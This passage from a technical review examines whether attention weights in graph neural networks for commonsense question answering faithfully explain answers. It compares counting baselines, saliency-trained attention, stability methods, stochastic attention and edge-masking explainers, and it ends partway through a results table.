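Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) test a trained system more directly in *GRACE*. One of their questions is which currency is used in the country whose capital is Paris. A system that answers "euro" may have followed the graph from Paris to France to the euro, or learned the answer from text. To distinguish these cases, they keep the question and answer choices fixed and change the graph in specific ways.

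The dataset contains 4,028 questions, each with an intact graph and four altered ones. One altered graph is missing an edge on the path to the answer, so the system should choose "insufficient information". Another replaces the euro with the French franc, and a system that follows its graph should switch to that answer. Others keep the path but add misleading entities, which should not change the answer.

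When Pham and colleagues gave a language model the graphs with the path cut, it correctly chose "insufficient information" 55.4% of the time. In most of the other cases, it gave another answer even though the graph no longer supported one. Adding a component that estimated whether the graph contained enough evidence raised the 55.4% to 67.9%.

Replacing a fact with one that supports a different answer has an advantage over shuffling or deleting facts, because researchers can predict which answer the model should give next. An unfamiliar graph might make a model change its answer, but is unlikely to make it repeatedly choose the one the new fact supports. For QA-GNN, a researcher could change the facts around *building* so that they support another choice in the elevator question. Switching to that choice would be good evidence that QA-GNN had used those facts. If it still answered "office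 building", the route through *building* would be a poor explanation of its answer, even if the edges along it had high attention weights.

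## Is the graph part reasoning along edges or counting them?

A model might gain accuracy from retrieved facts without following any path from the question to the answer, by preferring answer choices whose subgraphs contain more edges of certain kinds. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *GNN is a Counter?*, suggest that the graph networks in KagNet, MHGRN and QA-GNN may do little more than this. They built a model that only adds up one number per edge, and it was at least as accurate as QA-GNN on CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA. Counting is therefore enough to do well on these benchmarks, but this result doesn't prove that QA-GNN counts edges.

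### Training a model to give up its parameters

Wang and colleagues first used sparse variational dropout, a method for shrinking networks, to look for parts that the existing models didn't need. The method replaces each parameter with a random value that varies around a learned average, and adds a term to the loss that penalises low noise relative to that average. Training keeps the noise low in parameters where it would harm the predictions, and lets it grow in the others until the method can set them to zero. The share of parameters that survive in a layer indicates how much of that layer the model needed.

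The pruned models were at least as accurate as the originals. On the CommonsenseQA test questions, QA-GNN scored 73.57% with the penalty and 73.41% without it, and KagNet and MHGRN each gained about 1.5 points.

In QA-GNN's attention layers, the query and key layers kept only a small share of their parameters, while the message layer kept more. The edge encoder, which turns the relation and the two node types into a relation embedding, kept a large share. The layer that processes the relevance scores could lose all its parameters. In all three models, the layer that processes the nodes' initial vectors could also lose all its parameters, even though those vectors are the graph network's main source of information about what *elevator* or *basement* means.

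### What small query and key layers imply

Pruning shrank the query and key layers most obviously in the first three of QA-GNN's five layers. If it had emptied them completely, all the edges from a node would have had the same attention score, and their weights would have depended only on how many edges the node had. Wang and colleagues similarly suggest that attention may degenerate into a linear function if the query and key layers are removed.

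But the query and key layers did keep some parameters, and the share a layer keeps is a poor measure of its importance. QA-GNN's key layer has 600 inputs and 200 outputs, so a tenth of its 120,000 parameters would be 12,000. The edge encoder has roughly 49,000 parameters and would have to keep about a quarter of them to have as many left.

A layer can also have a large effect with very few parameters. Suppose one coordinate of the query is always 10, and the matching coordinate of the key is one number from the relation embedding multiplied by a learned parameter. That parameter could determine which relations get most of the attention weight, even if every other parameter in the key layer were zero.

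The penalty also produced a new model. Ordinary training doesn't push QA-GNN toward simple attention, so an ordinary QA-GNN may rely on its query and key layers more than the pruned version did. But the experiment does show that QA-GNN can reach the same accuracy with much simpler attention layers, so some of the differences between its attention weights may be unnecessary for that accuracy.

The emptied relevance layer seems to conflict with QA-GNN's own ablation, in which removing relevance scores lowered accuracy on the development questions by about one point. The pruning penalty may explain this, since it raised accuracy on the same questions from 76.54% to 77.64%. Yasunaga and colleagues introduced relevance scores partly because irrelevant nodes can lead to overfitting, where a model learns accidental patterns in its training data. A penalty on parameters also reduces overfitting,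 so it could have made the scores redundant. Relevance scores also select the 200 nodes that stay in the subgraph, and emptying a layer inside the network doesn't undo that selection.

The results for node types conflict less. Pruning shrank the layer that embeds node types, although removing them had also lowered QA-GNN's score by about a point. But the pruned model still received node types through the edge encoder.

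### How Graph Soft Counter works

These results led Wang and colleagues to design Graph Soft Counter, which uses no node vectors, relevance scores or attention. Its edge encoder takes an edge's relation and the types of its two nodes, and outputs a number between 0 and 1. There are four node types and 38 relations, counting the reversed copies and the relations on the context node's edges. The encoder is therefore equivalent to a table of 4 × 38 × 4 = 608 numbers, many of which are for combinations that never occur.

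Every node starts with a value of 0. In each of two layers, every edge adds its source node's current value to its own number, and every node then takes the sum of the numbers on its incoming edges as its new value. The context node's value after the second layer is the graph score. The model adds this to a score from the text encoder and picks the choice with the highest total.

For example, suppose a question mentions *elevator* and *basement*, the answer choice is *office building*, and the graph places both in office buildings. If we make up some numbers, the encoder might give 0.3 to an AtLocation edge from a question entity to an answer entity, 0.2 to its reversed copy, and 0.1 to each edge to or from the context node.

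| Node | Sum of incoming edges in layer 1 | Its edge to the context node in layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| *elevator* | 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 | 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4 |
| *basement* | 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 | 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4 |
| *office building* | 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.7 | 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8 |

The graph score is 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.6. A choice that also matched one node but had no facts linking it to the question would get 0.6, all of it from edges to and from the context node. The two facts therefore add 1.0, or 0.5 for each fact and its reversed copy. They would change the answer if the text encoder scored the other choice higher by less than 1.0.

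With two layers, the calculation reduces to a weighted count:

$$S_{\text{graph}} = \sum_{\tau} n_{\tau} v_{\tau}$$

Here $\tau$ is a combination of relation and node types, $v_\tau$ is the number the encoder assigns to it, and $n_\tau$ is how many edges of that kind enter the context node or a mentioned entity.

### How accurate the counter was

Graph Soft Counter has about 3,000 learned parameters, compared with 2.8 million in QA-GNN's graph network. Wang and colleagues also tried a model with no message passing. They counted how often each combination of relation and node types occurred in a subgraph and gave the counts to a small two-layer network. The table shows accuracy on the test questions in 2021, with RoBERTa-large as the text encoder.

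| Model | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|
| Text encoder alone | 68.69% | 64.80% |
| QA-GNN | 73.41% | 67.80% |
| Graph Soft Counter | 74.48% | 70.33% |
| Plain count of edge types | 74.13% | not reported |

The counters matched QA-GNN, but the evidence that they were better is weak. Their 1.07-point lead on CommonsenseQA is about 13 of the 1,241 test questions, and QA-GNN's runs varied by ±0.92 points. On the official leaderboard, Graph Soft Counter scored 76.2% and QA-GNN 76.1%.

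On OpenBookQA, QA-GNN's three runs scored 70.20%, 64.80% and 68.40%. Its originally published average was 70.53%, level with the counter, but Wang and colleagues found that this figure came from picking the version of each model that did best on the test questions. They recalculated the average using the development questions to pick the versions, which is the fair method and the one they used for their own model. The counter's lead was larger, at 86.67% against 82.77%, when the text encoder also received relevant science facts as text.

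Graph Soft Counter did best when its graph held only the entities mentioned in the question and the choice, usually fewer than 32 nodes. Its accuracy on CommonsenseQA was lower, at 73.89%, when the graph could include up to 256 retrieved nodes. The smaller graph would leave out *sea* and *ocean*, so only a direct edge could join *crab* and *salt water*. Yet QA-GNN's traces look like reasoning because of nodes like *sea* and *ocean*, which link the question to the answer.

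Equal accuracy is less secure evidence that existing graph networks count, because two models can get the same share of questions right in different ways. Wang and colleagues say only that the existing networks "may only carry out some simple reasoning such as counting". They also found that the more accurate a model was, the more correct answers it shared with Graph Soft Counter. But this overlap would tend to rise with accuracy anyway, because a more accurate model has more correct answers to share. Even two runs of Graph Soft Counter were both right on only 69% of the questions.

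### Exact contributions that ignore the entities

The values in Graph Soft Counter avoid several problems with attention weights. Each value is a term in the graph score, so deleting an edge between two mentioned entities lowers the score by exactly that edge's value. There is no softmax to shift the deleted edge's share to other edges, or separate message that could reverse the value's effect. If two edges carry the same information, both still count in full. A developer could therefore print a completely faithful explanation of the graph score.

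The values would make a strange explanation, because they don't depend on which entities an edge joins. If the graph contained the false fact (crab, AtLocation, office building) and the question mentioned crabs, that edge would add the same 0.3 as the one from *elevator*. The values also don't depend on the question's wording, so removing "not" from the question about the round brush would leave each choice's graph score unchanged, as long as the same entities were matched. Any response to the negation would have to come from the text encoder.

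Wang and colleagues write that edges with higher values are more important and can contribute more to the score. This is true of the graph score but not of which answer the model picks. In their list of the 30 highest values, the top nine are all for edges between two question entities, led by a reversed "desires" edge at 0.96. The highest value for an edge that involves an answer entity is 0.31. All the choices for a question share the same question entities, so edges between those entities normally add the same amount to every choice's score and can't affect which one wins. The exception is when a choice repeats a word from the question, because the repetition may change a node's type.

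An interface that showed the edges with the highest values would thus often show edges that made no difference to the answer. Training also puts little pressure on the model to lower those values. To explain an answer, the interface would have to show which edges differ between the chosen answer and the next-best one, along with the difference between their text scores.

### Does counting work only on these benchmarks?

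A defender of graph networks could argue that Wang and colleagues' results reflect the two sets of questions they used rather than what graph networks can do. Question writers created CommonsenseQA from ConceptNet, so the number and kind of edges between a question and its answer choices may reflect how the dataset was made.

Later work suggests the pattern is somewhat broader. In *Great Truths are Always Simple*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2022) removed QA-GNN's text encoder and tested the graph encoder alone. It still worked when they reduced each node's starting vector to a single number, but randomly removing a considerable share of the edges made it significantly less accurate. They conclude that relations are the key information. However, deleting an edge removes both its label and the connection, so the result would be much the same if the network relied mainly on the number of connections.

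Jiang and colleagues then built their own counter that counts paths instead of edges. It finds paths of up to two edges between a question entity and an answer entity. For each path, it keeps only the relations and whether each node comes from the question, the answer or neither. A small network assigns a number to each kind of path, and the model multiplies that number by how often the path occurs and adds up the results. With 4,700 parameters, the path counter scored 74.03% on CommonsenseQA and 69.20% on OpenBookQA.

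Jiang and colleagues also tested the simpler graph encoder on questions about social situations, physical common sense, and cause and effect. It matched or beat the more complex graph encoders on all three, with gains over the text encoder alone of 0.6, 1.9 and 4.0 points. This makes it less likely that the result comes from how CommonsenseQA was written, but the tests all used ConceptNet, so the result could still depend on that graph.

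Small models may also have an advantage here because they need less training data, regardless of how larger models reason. When Jiang and colleagues trained on only 10% of the CommonsenseQA questions, their path counter scored 56.51%, the text encoder alone 42.84% and QA-GNN 37.77%, so adding QA-GNN's graph network to the encoder made it worse. Even the full training set has fewer than 10,000 questions, and QA-GNN might have learned more from a larger one.

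Some tasks can't be solved by adding up positive numbers. One example, from Yasunaga and colleagues' pilot study on logical queries, is finding the presidents of European countries that have not held the World Cup. Suppose two candidates have identical subgraphs, except that one candidate's country has an edge to the World Cup. In Graph Soft Counter, an extra edge can never lower a score, so the graph score could not favour the correct candidate, the one without the edge. QA-GNN did much better than a language model alone on such queries, which suggests that it can do more than add positive counts. But the pilot didn't test a counting model, and a network that receives plain counts could learn to penalise an edge.

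In slides for a conference talk, Wang and colleagues claim that Graph Soft Counter also outperformed other graph networks on MetaQA, a set of questions about films. This would extend the result beyond ConceptNet, but a counter's success on a new dataset doesn't show how the other networks solve it.

In *Relation-Aware Language-Graph Transformer for Question Answering*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2022) represent each path by its relations, its node types and the difference between the vectors of its two end nodes, so their model receives information about the entities. The paths and the words of the question then exchange information through attention. They reported state-of-the-art results on CommonsenseQA, OpenBookQA and a set of medical exam questions. This is some evidence that these graphs offer more than counts, but they changed too many things at once to show that the entities were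 responsible.

How a graph network combines messages may matter less than its designers hoped. In *Subgraph Retrieval Enhanced by Graph-Text Alignment for Commonsense Question Answering* (2024), switching among three quite different graph encoders changed accuracy by only about 0.5% on two datasets. The comparison didn't include an encoder that only counts edges, so the three may all have learned the same useful reasoning or may not have needed any.

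A more direct test would replace the entities in a trained QA-GNN's subgraph with unrelated ones, while keeping every edge, relation and node type. Aglionby and Teufel shuffled whole graphs between questions, which changes both the entities and the counts. If QA-GNN still answered "office building" after *elevator*, *basement* and *building* were replaced with *crab*, *violin* and *cloud*, the names on the displayed path would not have affected the answer. If its answer changed, counting alone could not explain the change.

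## Can training make attention weights more reliable explanations?

Training can make attention weights more stable and make a prediction depend more on the edges with high weights. It is harder to show that the trained weights describe how a model reached its answer. Because ordinary training rewards only correct answers, researchers have added loss terms that favour certain weights, or changed the network so that the weights control what reaches the prediction.

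### Teaching attention which facts help

Chan, Xu and colleagues (2021) point out in *SALKG* that question-answering models never learn explicitly which parts of the graph to use. Their method, SalKG, measures which parts help the model and trains the model's attention to match. This attention combines the vectors of nodes or paths into one graph vector, so SalKG doesn't train the weights on single edges.

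The measure is called saliency. Coarse saliency rates the whole graph by comparing a model that uses it with one that has only a text encoder. If $p_G$ and $p_T$ are the probabilities that the two models give to an answer choice, the coarse saliency is:

$$s = \begin{cases} p_G - p_T & \text{if the choice is correct} \\ p_T - p_G & \text{if the choice is wrong} \end{cases}$$

Fine saliency rates a single node or path, usually by removing it and measuring how much the choice's probability falls. If removing *building* lowers the probability of "office building" from 0.6 to 0.4, the node's saliency is 0.2 when that choice is correct and −0.2 when it is wrong. A threshold then turns the scores into the labels "useful" and "not useful".

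The training loss adds a saliency term to the usual loss for wrong answers:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{saliency}}$$

In the fine version, the saliency term penalises attention weights that differ from the labels. In the coarse version, an extra network predicts whether the graph will help and uses that prediction to combine the two models' answers. A hybrid version does both. The table shows average test accuracy from 2021 for MHGRN and for RN, a simpler model that encodes paths. Both use RoBERTa-large as the text encoder.

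| Training | MHGRN, CommonsenseQA | RN, CommonsenseQA | MHGRN, OpenBookQA | RN, OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text encoder alone | 69.65% | 69.65% | 68.73% | 68.73% |
| Graph with ordinary attention | 73.14% | 71.37% | 68.87% | 66.80% |
| SalKG, fine | 70.00% | 71.64% | 64.82% | 62.29% |
| SalKG, fine, with random labels | 73.09% | 69.08% | 57.60% | 48.53% |
| SalKG, coarse | 73.64% | 73.11% | 69.93% | 71.29% |
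| SalKG, hybrid | 73.37% | 74.13% | 70.20% | 70.47% |

The coarse and hybrid versions usually raised accuracy slightly, by at most 2.76 points. The fine version, which trains attention alone, was less accurate than ordinary attention in nine of the 11 combinations of model, text encoder and dataset that Chan and colleagues tested. In four of the 11, random labels gave better accuracy than saliency labels. These comparisons are noisy, since a separate set of four runs gave 72.68% accuracy for the fine version of MHGRN on CommonsenseQA instead of 70.00%.

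Chan and colleagues think the fine version overfits because it has to attend to particular facts even on questions where the graph doesn't help. The hybrid version avoids this by relying on the text-only model for those questions.

They also gave models the saliency labels for the test questions, which raised MHGRN's accuracy on CommonsenseQA to as high as 98.63%. They treat such results as upper bounds on what the labels could add. But the labels are computed using the correct answers. The labels mark parts of the graph that raise the score of the correct choice and lower the scores of wrong ones, so they partly reveal the answer. The 98.63% is therefore weak evidence of how useful the facts are.

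Because the saliency labels depend on the correct answers, the trained weights are doubtful as explanations. The labels mark facts that should have helped the model, but a faithful explanation of a mistake has to show what led to it. For a wrong choice, the labels mark facts that lower its score, so if the model picks that choice anyway, an interface might display facts that count against the answer as reasons for it. Chan and colleagues measured accuracy but did not test whether removing heavily weighted facts changed the retrained model's answers.

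### Making the graph encoder agree with the whole model

Zhai and Zubiaga, who had found that models often change their answers when disconnected from their text encoders, tried to train this disagreement away. Besides counting matching answers, which they call fidelity, they define a consistency measure that compares the probabilities of all the answer choices:

$$J = \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, A) + (1-\lambda)\, \mathrm{KL}(P' \,\|\, A)$$

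Here $P$ contains the full model's probabilities, $P'$ contains those of the reduced model, which lacks the text encoder, and $A$ is their average. KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, so $J$ is zero when the two models give identical probabilities. If the full model gives two choices probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the reduced model gives them 0.6 and 0.4, both models pick the same answer, but $J$ is about 0.06 when $\lambda$ is 0.5.

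Their training method, LKDA, adds this divergence to the usual loss. The table shows test results before and after.

| Model | Agreement, CommonsenseQA | Agreement, OpenBookQA | Accuracy, CommonsenseQA | Accuracy, OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QA-GNN | 39.8% → 98.7% | 45.5% → 98.0% | 73.3% → 73.4% | 70.4% → 80.0% |
| GreaseLM | 40.7% → 98.0% | 62.7% → 99.6% | 74.2% → 74.2% | 71.6% → 82.4% |
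| MHGRN | 51.0% → 95.0% | 73.0% → 97.4% | 71.1% → 71.2% | 67.4% → 66.6% |

QA-GNN is said to give the same answer without its text encoder 98.7% of the time, which seems suspiciously high. At that rate, if the full model is right on 73.4% of CommonsenseQA questions, the reduced model must be right on at least 72.1%. But Aglionby and Teufel's QA-GNN reached only 30.46% accuracy when they removed the text vector from the scorer and froze the text encoder.

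The most likely explanation is that the question's text still reaches QA-GNN's graph encoder through the context node, because Zhai and Zubiaga leave the node features unchanged when they detach the text encoder. Training for agreement could then teach the graph encoder to pass on the text encoder's answer, so the two models would agree even if none of the facts mattered. Running the trained model with shuffled graphs would test this.

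Zhai and Zubiaga tested attention more directly by masking nodes in the last graph layer of QA-GNN and GreaseLM, either in order of attention weight or at random, and measuring accuracy on CommonsenseQA. Masking about 10% of the nodes hardly changed the original QA-GNN's accuracy but lowered the LKDA-trained version's by around 10 points. In the LKDA-trained models, masking high-attention nodes always reduced accuracy faster than masking random ones.

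So the trained models depended more on the contents of their graph nodes, and attention identified the important nodes better than chance. But random masking also hurt the trained models more than the original ones, so part of the change doesn't depend on which nodes had high weights. The experiment also doesn't distinguish nodes that matter for their facts from nodes that matter because they carry information about the question.

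### Keeping the weights stable

If adding one irrelevant connection to a graph completely reorders the attention weights, users have little reason to trust them. *Faithful Interpretation for Graph Neural Networks* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method meant to prevent this, called Faithful Graph Attention-based Interpretation (FGAI). It replaces a network's attention weights $a$ with new weights $\tilde a$ that must have four properties. The overlap $V_k$ is the share of the $k$ heaviest edges that two sets of weights have in common, $y$ is the network's output, and $D$ measures the distance between outputs.

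| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Similar ranking | $V_{k_1}(\tilde a, a)$ is close to 1 |
| Stable ranking | $V_{k_2}(\tilde a, \tilde a + \rho)$ stays close to 1 for every small change $\rho$ |
| Similar prediction | $D(y(\tilde a), y(a))$ is small |
| Stable prediction | $D(y(\tilde a), y(\tilde a + \delta))$ stays small for every small change $\delta$ |

A similar ranking alone would not be enough. Weights of 0.9, 0.051 and 0.049 rank three edges in the same order as weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, but could produce a very different prediction. Hu and colleagues apply the changes $\rho$ and $\delta$ to the weights instead of the graph because they reason that any disturbance to the graph will eventually alter the weights.

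The training objective has one term for each property:

$$\min_{\tilde a}\; D(y(\tilde a), y(a)) + \lambda_1 L_{k_1}(a, \tilde a) + \lambda_2 \max_{\delta} D(y(\tilde a), y(\tilde a + \delta)) + \lambda_3 \max_{\rho} L_{k_2}(\tilde a, \tilde a + \rho)$$

Training can't use the overlap directly because it changes in jumps, so the method uses $L_k$, a smooth substitute for the negative of the overlap. For the two stability terms, the method searches for the small change that does the most damage and then adjusts the weights to limit that damage.

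Hu and colleagues tested FGAI by adding edges and neighbouring nodes to a few randomly chosen nodes. The table shows F1 scores on a graph of Amazon photo products before and after these additions. One of the comparison methods, adversarial training, trains a network on deliberately altered inputs.

| Training | GAT, before | GAT, after | GATv2, before | GATv2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.821 | 0.236 | 0.801 | 0.366 |
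| Layer normalisation | 0.443 | 0.439 | 0.411 | 0.409 |
| Adversarial training | 0.845 | 0.823 | 0.884 | 0.875 |
| FGAI | 0.867 | 0.864 | 0.816 | 0.825 |

FGAI almost eliminated the collapse in performance and reduced the average change in the original graph attention network's weights to about a fifth. But adversarial training reduced that change almost as much and gave better predictions with GATv2, so the terms that protect the ranking may not have added much on this dataset.

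### Is stability the same as faithfulness?

Stability and faithfulness are different properties, and Bahi lists unstable explanations and the difficulty of judging faithfulness as separate problems. If a network gave every neighbour the same weight, its weights would be perfectly stable on a fixed graph but would not show which neighbour mattered.

A faithful explanation sometimes has to be unstable because the model's predictions are unstable. In the Amazon experiment, the added edges changed most of the ordinary network's correct predictions into wrong ones, and an explanation that stayed the same would not have reflected this change. FGAI partly avoids the problem by making predictions stable as well, but none of its four properties involves comparing an edge's weight with its effect on the output. The first property also ties the new weights to the old ranking, so if the old weights emphasised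 the wrong edges, the new ones will tend to do so too.

Requiring a stable ranking can create a false difference between edges. Suppose two edges carry identical messages and equal weights would describe their roles accurately. A tiny change could put either edge first, so equal weights fail the stability test for k = 1. To pass, the network has to give one edge a clearly larger weight. This wouldn't change the prediction, because the messages are identical, but a user would see one edge as more important than the other.

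Hu and colleagues ran a test that bears on faithfulness. They removed between 10% and 50% of the edges, starting from either the highest or the lowest attention weight, and counted the correct predictions. Before any attack, removing high-attention edges did more damage than removing low-attention ones for every method, including ordinary training. After an attack that injected new nodes, removing low-attention edges from ordinarily trained networks increased the number of correct predictions, whereas with FGAI, removing high-attention edges still did more damage.

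The edges with low attention weights in the ordinary networks therefore mattered after the attack, but their weights did not reflect this. This is probably because when a node gains many connections, each one gets a smaller share of its attention, so those edges rank near the bottom across the whole graph even if together they control the node's prediction.

### Learning how much attention should count

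Magister and Liò let the network decide how much to use attention at all. In their Concept Graph Convolution (2026), the weight on a message mixes an attention weight with the fixed weight used in graph convolutional networks:

$$w_{ij} = (1 - \gamma)\,\tilde A_{ij} + \gamma\,\alpha_{ij}$$

Here $\tilde A_{ij}$ is the fixed weight, $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that each layer learns. An extra loss term pulls $\gamma$ towards 0.8 to encourage the use of attention.

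Training often moved $\gamma$ far below that target, to under 0.4 in most layers on four of the five node-classification tasks. These tasks mostly depend on the shape of the graph, such as whether a node belongs to a house-shaped group, and most of them start every node with the same features. When the messages are identical, attention weights that add up to 1 produce the same average whether a node has two neighbours or ten.

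One example comes from a variant that passes only concepts, which are learned categories of nodes. For a node at the bottom of a house, the layer gave attention weights of 0.48 and 0.34 to two neighbours in the house and 0.18 to a third neighbour outside it. Although this split looks like a good explanation, attention added only 0.048, 0.034 and 0.018 to the three weights because $\gamma$ was 0.10. The network had also assigned all three neighbours the same concept, so their messages were probably nearly identical and dividing the attention differently would have changed little. Magister and Liò advise caution with these scores because the network relied on them so little.

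An interface could use $\gamma$ to warn users when attention had little influence on a layer. But a high $\gamma$ wouldn't establish that the heaviest edges mattered. The experiments measured accuracy and how well the concepts predicted the labels, and didn't test the effect of removing edges.

### Making each edge earn its place

*Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism* (Miao, Liu and Li, 2022) introduces graph stochastic attention (GSAT), which trains a network to predict from a random subset of a graph's edges. GSAT computes a probability $p_{uv}$ for each edge from the vectors of its two nodes, then keeps the edge with that probability in each training pass.

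Each edge has a single probability that applies to the whole network, so weights from several layers don't need to be combined. This probability doesn't depend on how many other edges the edge's nodes have. The method also doesn't fix the number of edges in an explanation. Miao and colleagues consider this important because the groups of atoms that determine a molecule's solubility can be very small or very large.

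The objective balances accuracy against the information that the sampled graph $G_S$ retains about the original graph $G$:

$$\min\; -I(G_S; Y) + \beta\, I(G_S; G)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity tells us about another, and $Y$ is the correct label. Neither term is easy to calculate, so GSAT replaces them with bounds. The first becomes the ordinary prediction loss. The second becomes a penalty for edge probabilities that differ from a reference value $r$. *i-WiViG*, a 2025 system that applies the method to images, notes that this penalty is smallest when every edge has a probability of $r$. For one edge it is:

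$$p \log\frac{p}{r} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-r}$$

Suppose $r$ is 0.7, $\beta$ is 1, and the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 with a certain edge and 0.2 without it. If the probability of keeping the edge stays at 0.7, the penalty is zero, but the network lacks the edge in 30% of training passes and the average prediction loss is 0.56. Raising the probability of keeping the edge to 0.91 gives the lowest total loss, 0.37, of which 0.13 is the penalty. For an edge that makes no difference to the prediction, the total loss is lowest at 0.7.

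An edge that does nothing would therefore have a weight of 0.7, which a user would probably take as a sign of importance. The relevant quantity is how far the weight is above $r$. Redundancy is still a problem. If two edges carried the same information, so that either was enough, each would have a weight of about 0.77 in this example and look only slightly more useful than an irrelevant edge.

Across eight datasets, Miao and colleagues reported improvements over the best earlier methods of up to 20% in identifying the relevant edges and up to 5% in prediction accuracy. The accuracy gain is encouraging because SalKG's fine version usually lost accuracy. In one task, the classes were graphs with two or three house-shaped groups, and GSAT found the separate groups without being given their number. Miao and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, the selected subgraphs exclude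 patterns that are only accidentally correlated with the labels.

A match between the weights and the patterns that define a task isn't direct evidence of faithfulness, here or in Shin and colleagues' tests on synthetic graphs. But the weights are tied more closely to the prediction here than in ordinary attention, because the predictor had to work without low-probability edges during much of its training.

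### Can the decision still go elsewhere?

An added loss can improve the attention weights without changing what the decision depends on. In SalKG's fine version, attention could match the saliency labels perfectly while the scorer relied only on the text encoder. The low accuracy on OpenBookQA suggests that the scorer didn't rely entirely on the text encoder, since a model that ignored its graph should have done about as well as the text encoder alone. SalKG's coarse version shows how much the text-only model contributed to each answer, but the model that uses the graph also has a text encoder, so its contribution may come partly from the text.

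FGAI has no such safeguard, because a network can meet all four of its requirements while information reaches the prediction through edges with small weights. LKDA trains the graph encoder and the full model to agree, but the full model can give the same answer as the encoder without relying on it.

GSAT offers the strongest protection because no message passes along a dropped edge. It doesn't restrict information that bypasses the edges, so a developer who added it to QA-GNN would also have to remove the text encoder's direct path to the scorer and keep the context node from carrying the answer.

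GSAT's two-stage design has a subtler loophole. The stage that selects edges reads the whole graph first, so it could compute the answer and pass it to the second stage through its choice of edges, for example by keeping AtLocation edges for one class and IsA edges for another. Randomly dropping edges makes such a code less reliable but doesn't rule it out.

Even without a hidden code, a subgraph that reproduces the prediction may not reveal the rule behind it. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) warns that such explanations can be counter-intuitive and are not unique. Suppose one classifier outputs yes if a graph contains any AtLocation edge, and another outputs yes only if every edge is AtLocation. If all of a graph's edges are AtLocation, a single edge is enough to reproduce both classifiers' answers, but it doesn't show that the second classifier had to check all the others.

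## What other ways are there to find the edges that matter?

A developer can search for a few edges that are enough to preserve a prediction, train a second network to spot messages that aren't needed for the prediction, calculate how the output changes with each edge, or use a model whose output is a plain sum. These methods examine an edge's effect more directly than attention weights do, but none is guaranteed to be faithful.

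### A graph with a right answer

Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov (2020), in *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking*, designed a task with a known correct explanation. Every graph is a star in which 6 to 12 outer nodes each have one coloured edge to a central node. Given two colours, a network has to decide whether more edges have the first colour than the second. If the colours are red and blue, every red and blue edge matters and no other edge does.

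They didn't test attention on this task, but it is easy to construct a case where it misleads. Suppose a star has ten edges, and a network with one attention layer answers "more red" when its score is above 0:

| Edges | Number | Weight of each | Effect per unit of weight | Contribution of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 3 | 0.05 | +20 | +1 |
| Blue | 2 | 0.05 | −20 | −1 |
| Grey | 5 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |

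The score is 3 − 2 = 1, so the answer is correct. But grey edges have 75% of the attention weight, and an interface that showed the five heaviest edges would show only grey ones.

The examples below apply the other methods to this network. Unless stated otherwise, weakening an edge means scaling down its message while the attention weights stay the same.

### Searching for a mask

Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, explain a single prediction by looking for a small subgraph that is highly informative about it. A graph has too many subgraphs to try them all, so GNNExplainer gives each edge a mask value between 0 and 1 that scales the edge, and adjusts these values by gradient descent. In its usual form, the objective is:

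$$\min_{\omega}\; -\log P(\hat y \mid G_\omega) + \lambda_1 \sum_{(s,t)} \omega_{st} + \lambda_2 H(\omega)$$

Here $\hat y$ is the network's original prediction, and $G_\omega$ is the graph with each edge scaled by its mask value $\omega_{st}$. The second term penalises large explanations. The third uses the entropy $H$ to push the mask values towards 0 or 1. A threshold then removes the edges with low values.

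In the example, the usual logistic function converts a score of 1 to a probability of 0.73 for "more red". GNNExplainer can raise this to 0.95 by keeping the three red edges and removing the blue ones, and its size penalty removes the grey edges. The result is far better than the attention weights, but it omits the blue edges even though the network counted them. The network is also more confident on the reduced graph than it was on the original graph.

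The size penalty can remove red edges too. With a penalty of 0.1 per edge and a mask of only zeros and ones, keeping two red edges gives a total loss of 0.327, compared with 0.349 for keeping all three. GNNExplainer would therefore drop one of the three identical edges, chosen arbitrarily.

Ying and colleagues compared GNNExplainer with attention and gradients on four artificial datasets. In each, a node's class depends on a planted pattern, such as a house, a cycle or a grid. GNNExplainer identified the edges of these patterns 17.1% more accurately than the other two methods on average, and up to 43.0% more accurately on the hardest dataset. On molecules, attention and gradients both missed the rings of atoms.

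This is weak evidence against attention. Ying and colleagues trained a separate graph attention network for the attention baseline, so the baseline and GNNExplainer explained different models. They also averaged the attention weights over all layers, whereas Shin and colleagues later got much better results by following the weights to the target node. Finally, Ying and colleagues set the size of GNNExplainer's explanations to the size of the planted pattern, which a user would not know.

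### Testing which messages the model can do without

GraphMask, the method that Schlichtkrull and colleagues propose, makes a yes-or-no decision about every edge in every layer. A small network reads the message and the vectors of the two nodes, then outputs a gate $z$ of 0 or 1. If the gate is 0, a fixed vector $b$, learned once for each layer, replaces the message:

$$\tilde m_{st} = z_{st}\, m_{st} + (1 - z_{st})\, b$$

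GraphMask leaves the explained model unchanged and trains gates to keep as few messages as possible while the model's output stays within a set tolerance of the original. Gates that are exactly 0 or 1 can't be trained by gradient descent, so during training GraphMask uses random gates that can also take values in between. It replaces messages instead of deleting edges because a network trained on nodes with many neighbours may become unstable when some nodes have few.

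The same small network sets the gates for all examples, which guards against what Schlichtkrull and colleagues call hindsight bias. A search that handles one star at a time can keep a single red edge when the correct answer is "more red", and drop every edge when it is "not more red". Both masks preserve the answer, but they don't describe how the model reached it. GraphMask's gates have to work on many stars without access to the final answer. If they dropped the blue edges on every star, the output would be wrong whenever blue was more common, so they have to keep both colours.

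The table shows how well each method recovered the correct edges. Precision is the share of selected edges that are correct, and recall is the share of correct edges that the method selected.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search for the smallest subgraph | 100.0% | 16.7% |
| GNNExplainer | 100.0% | 16.8% |
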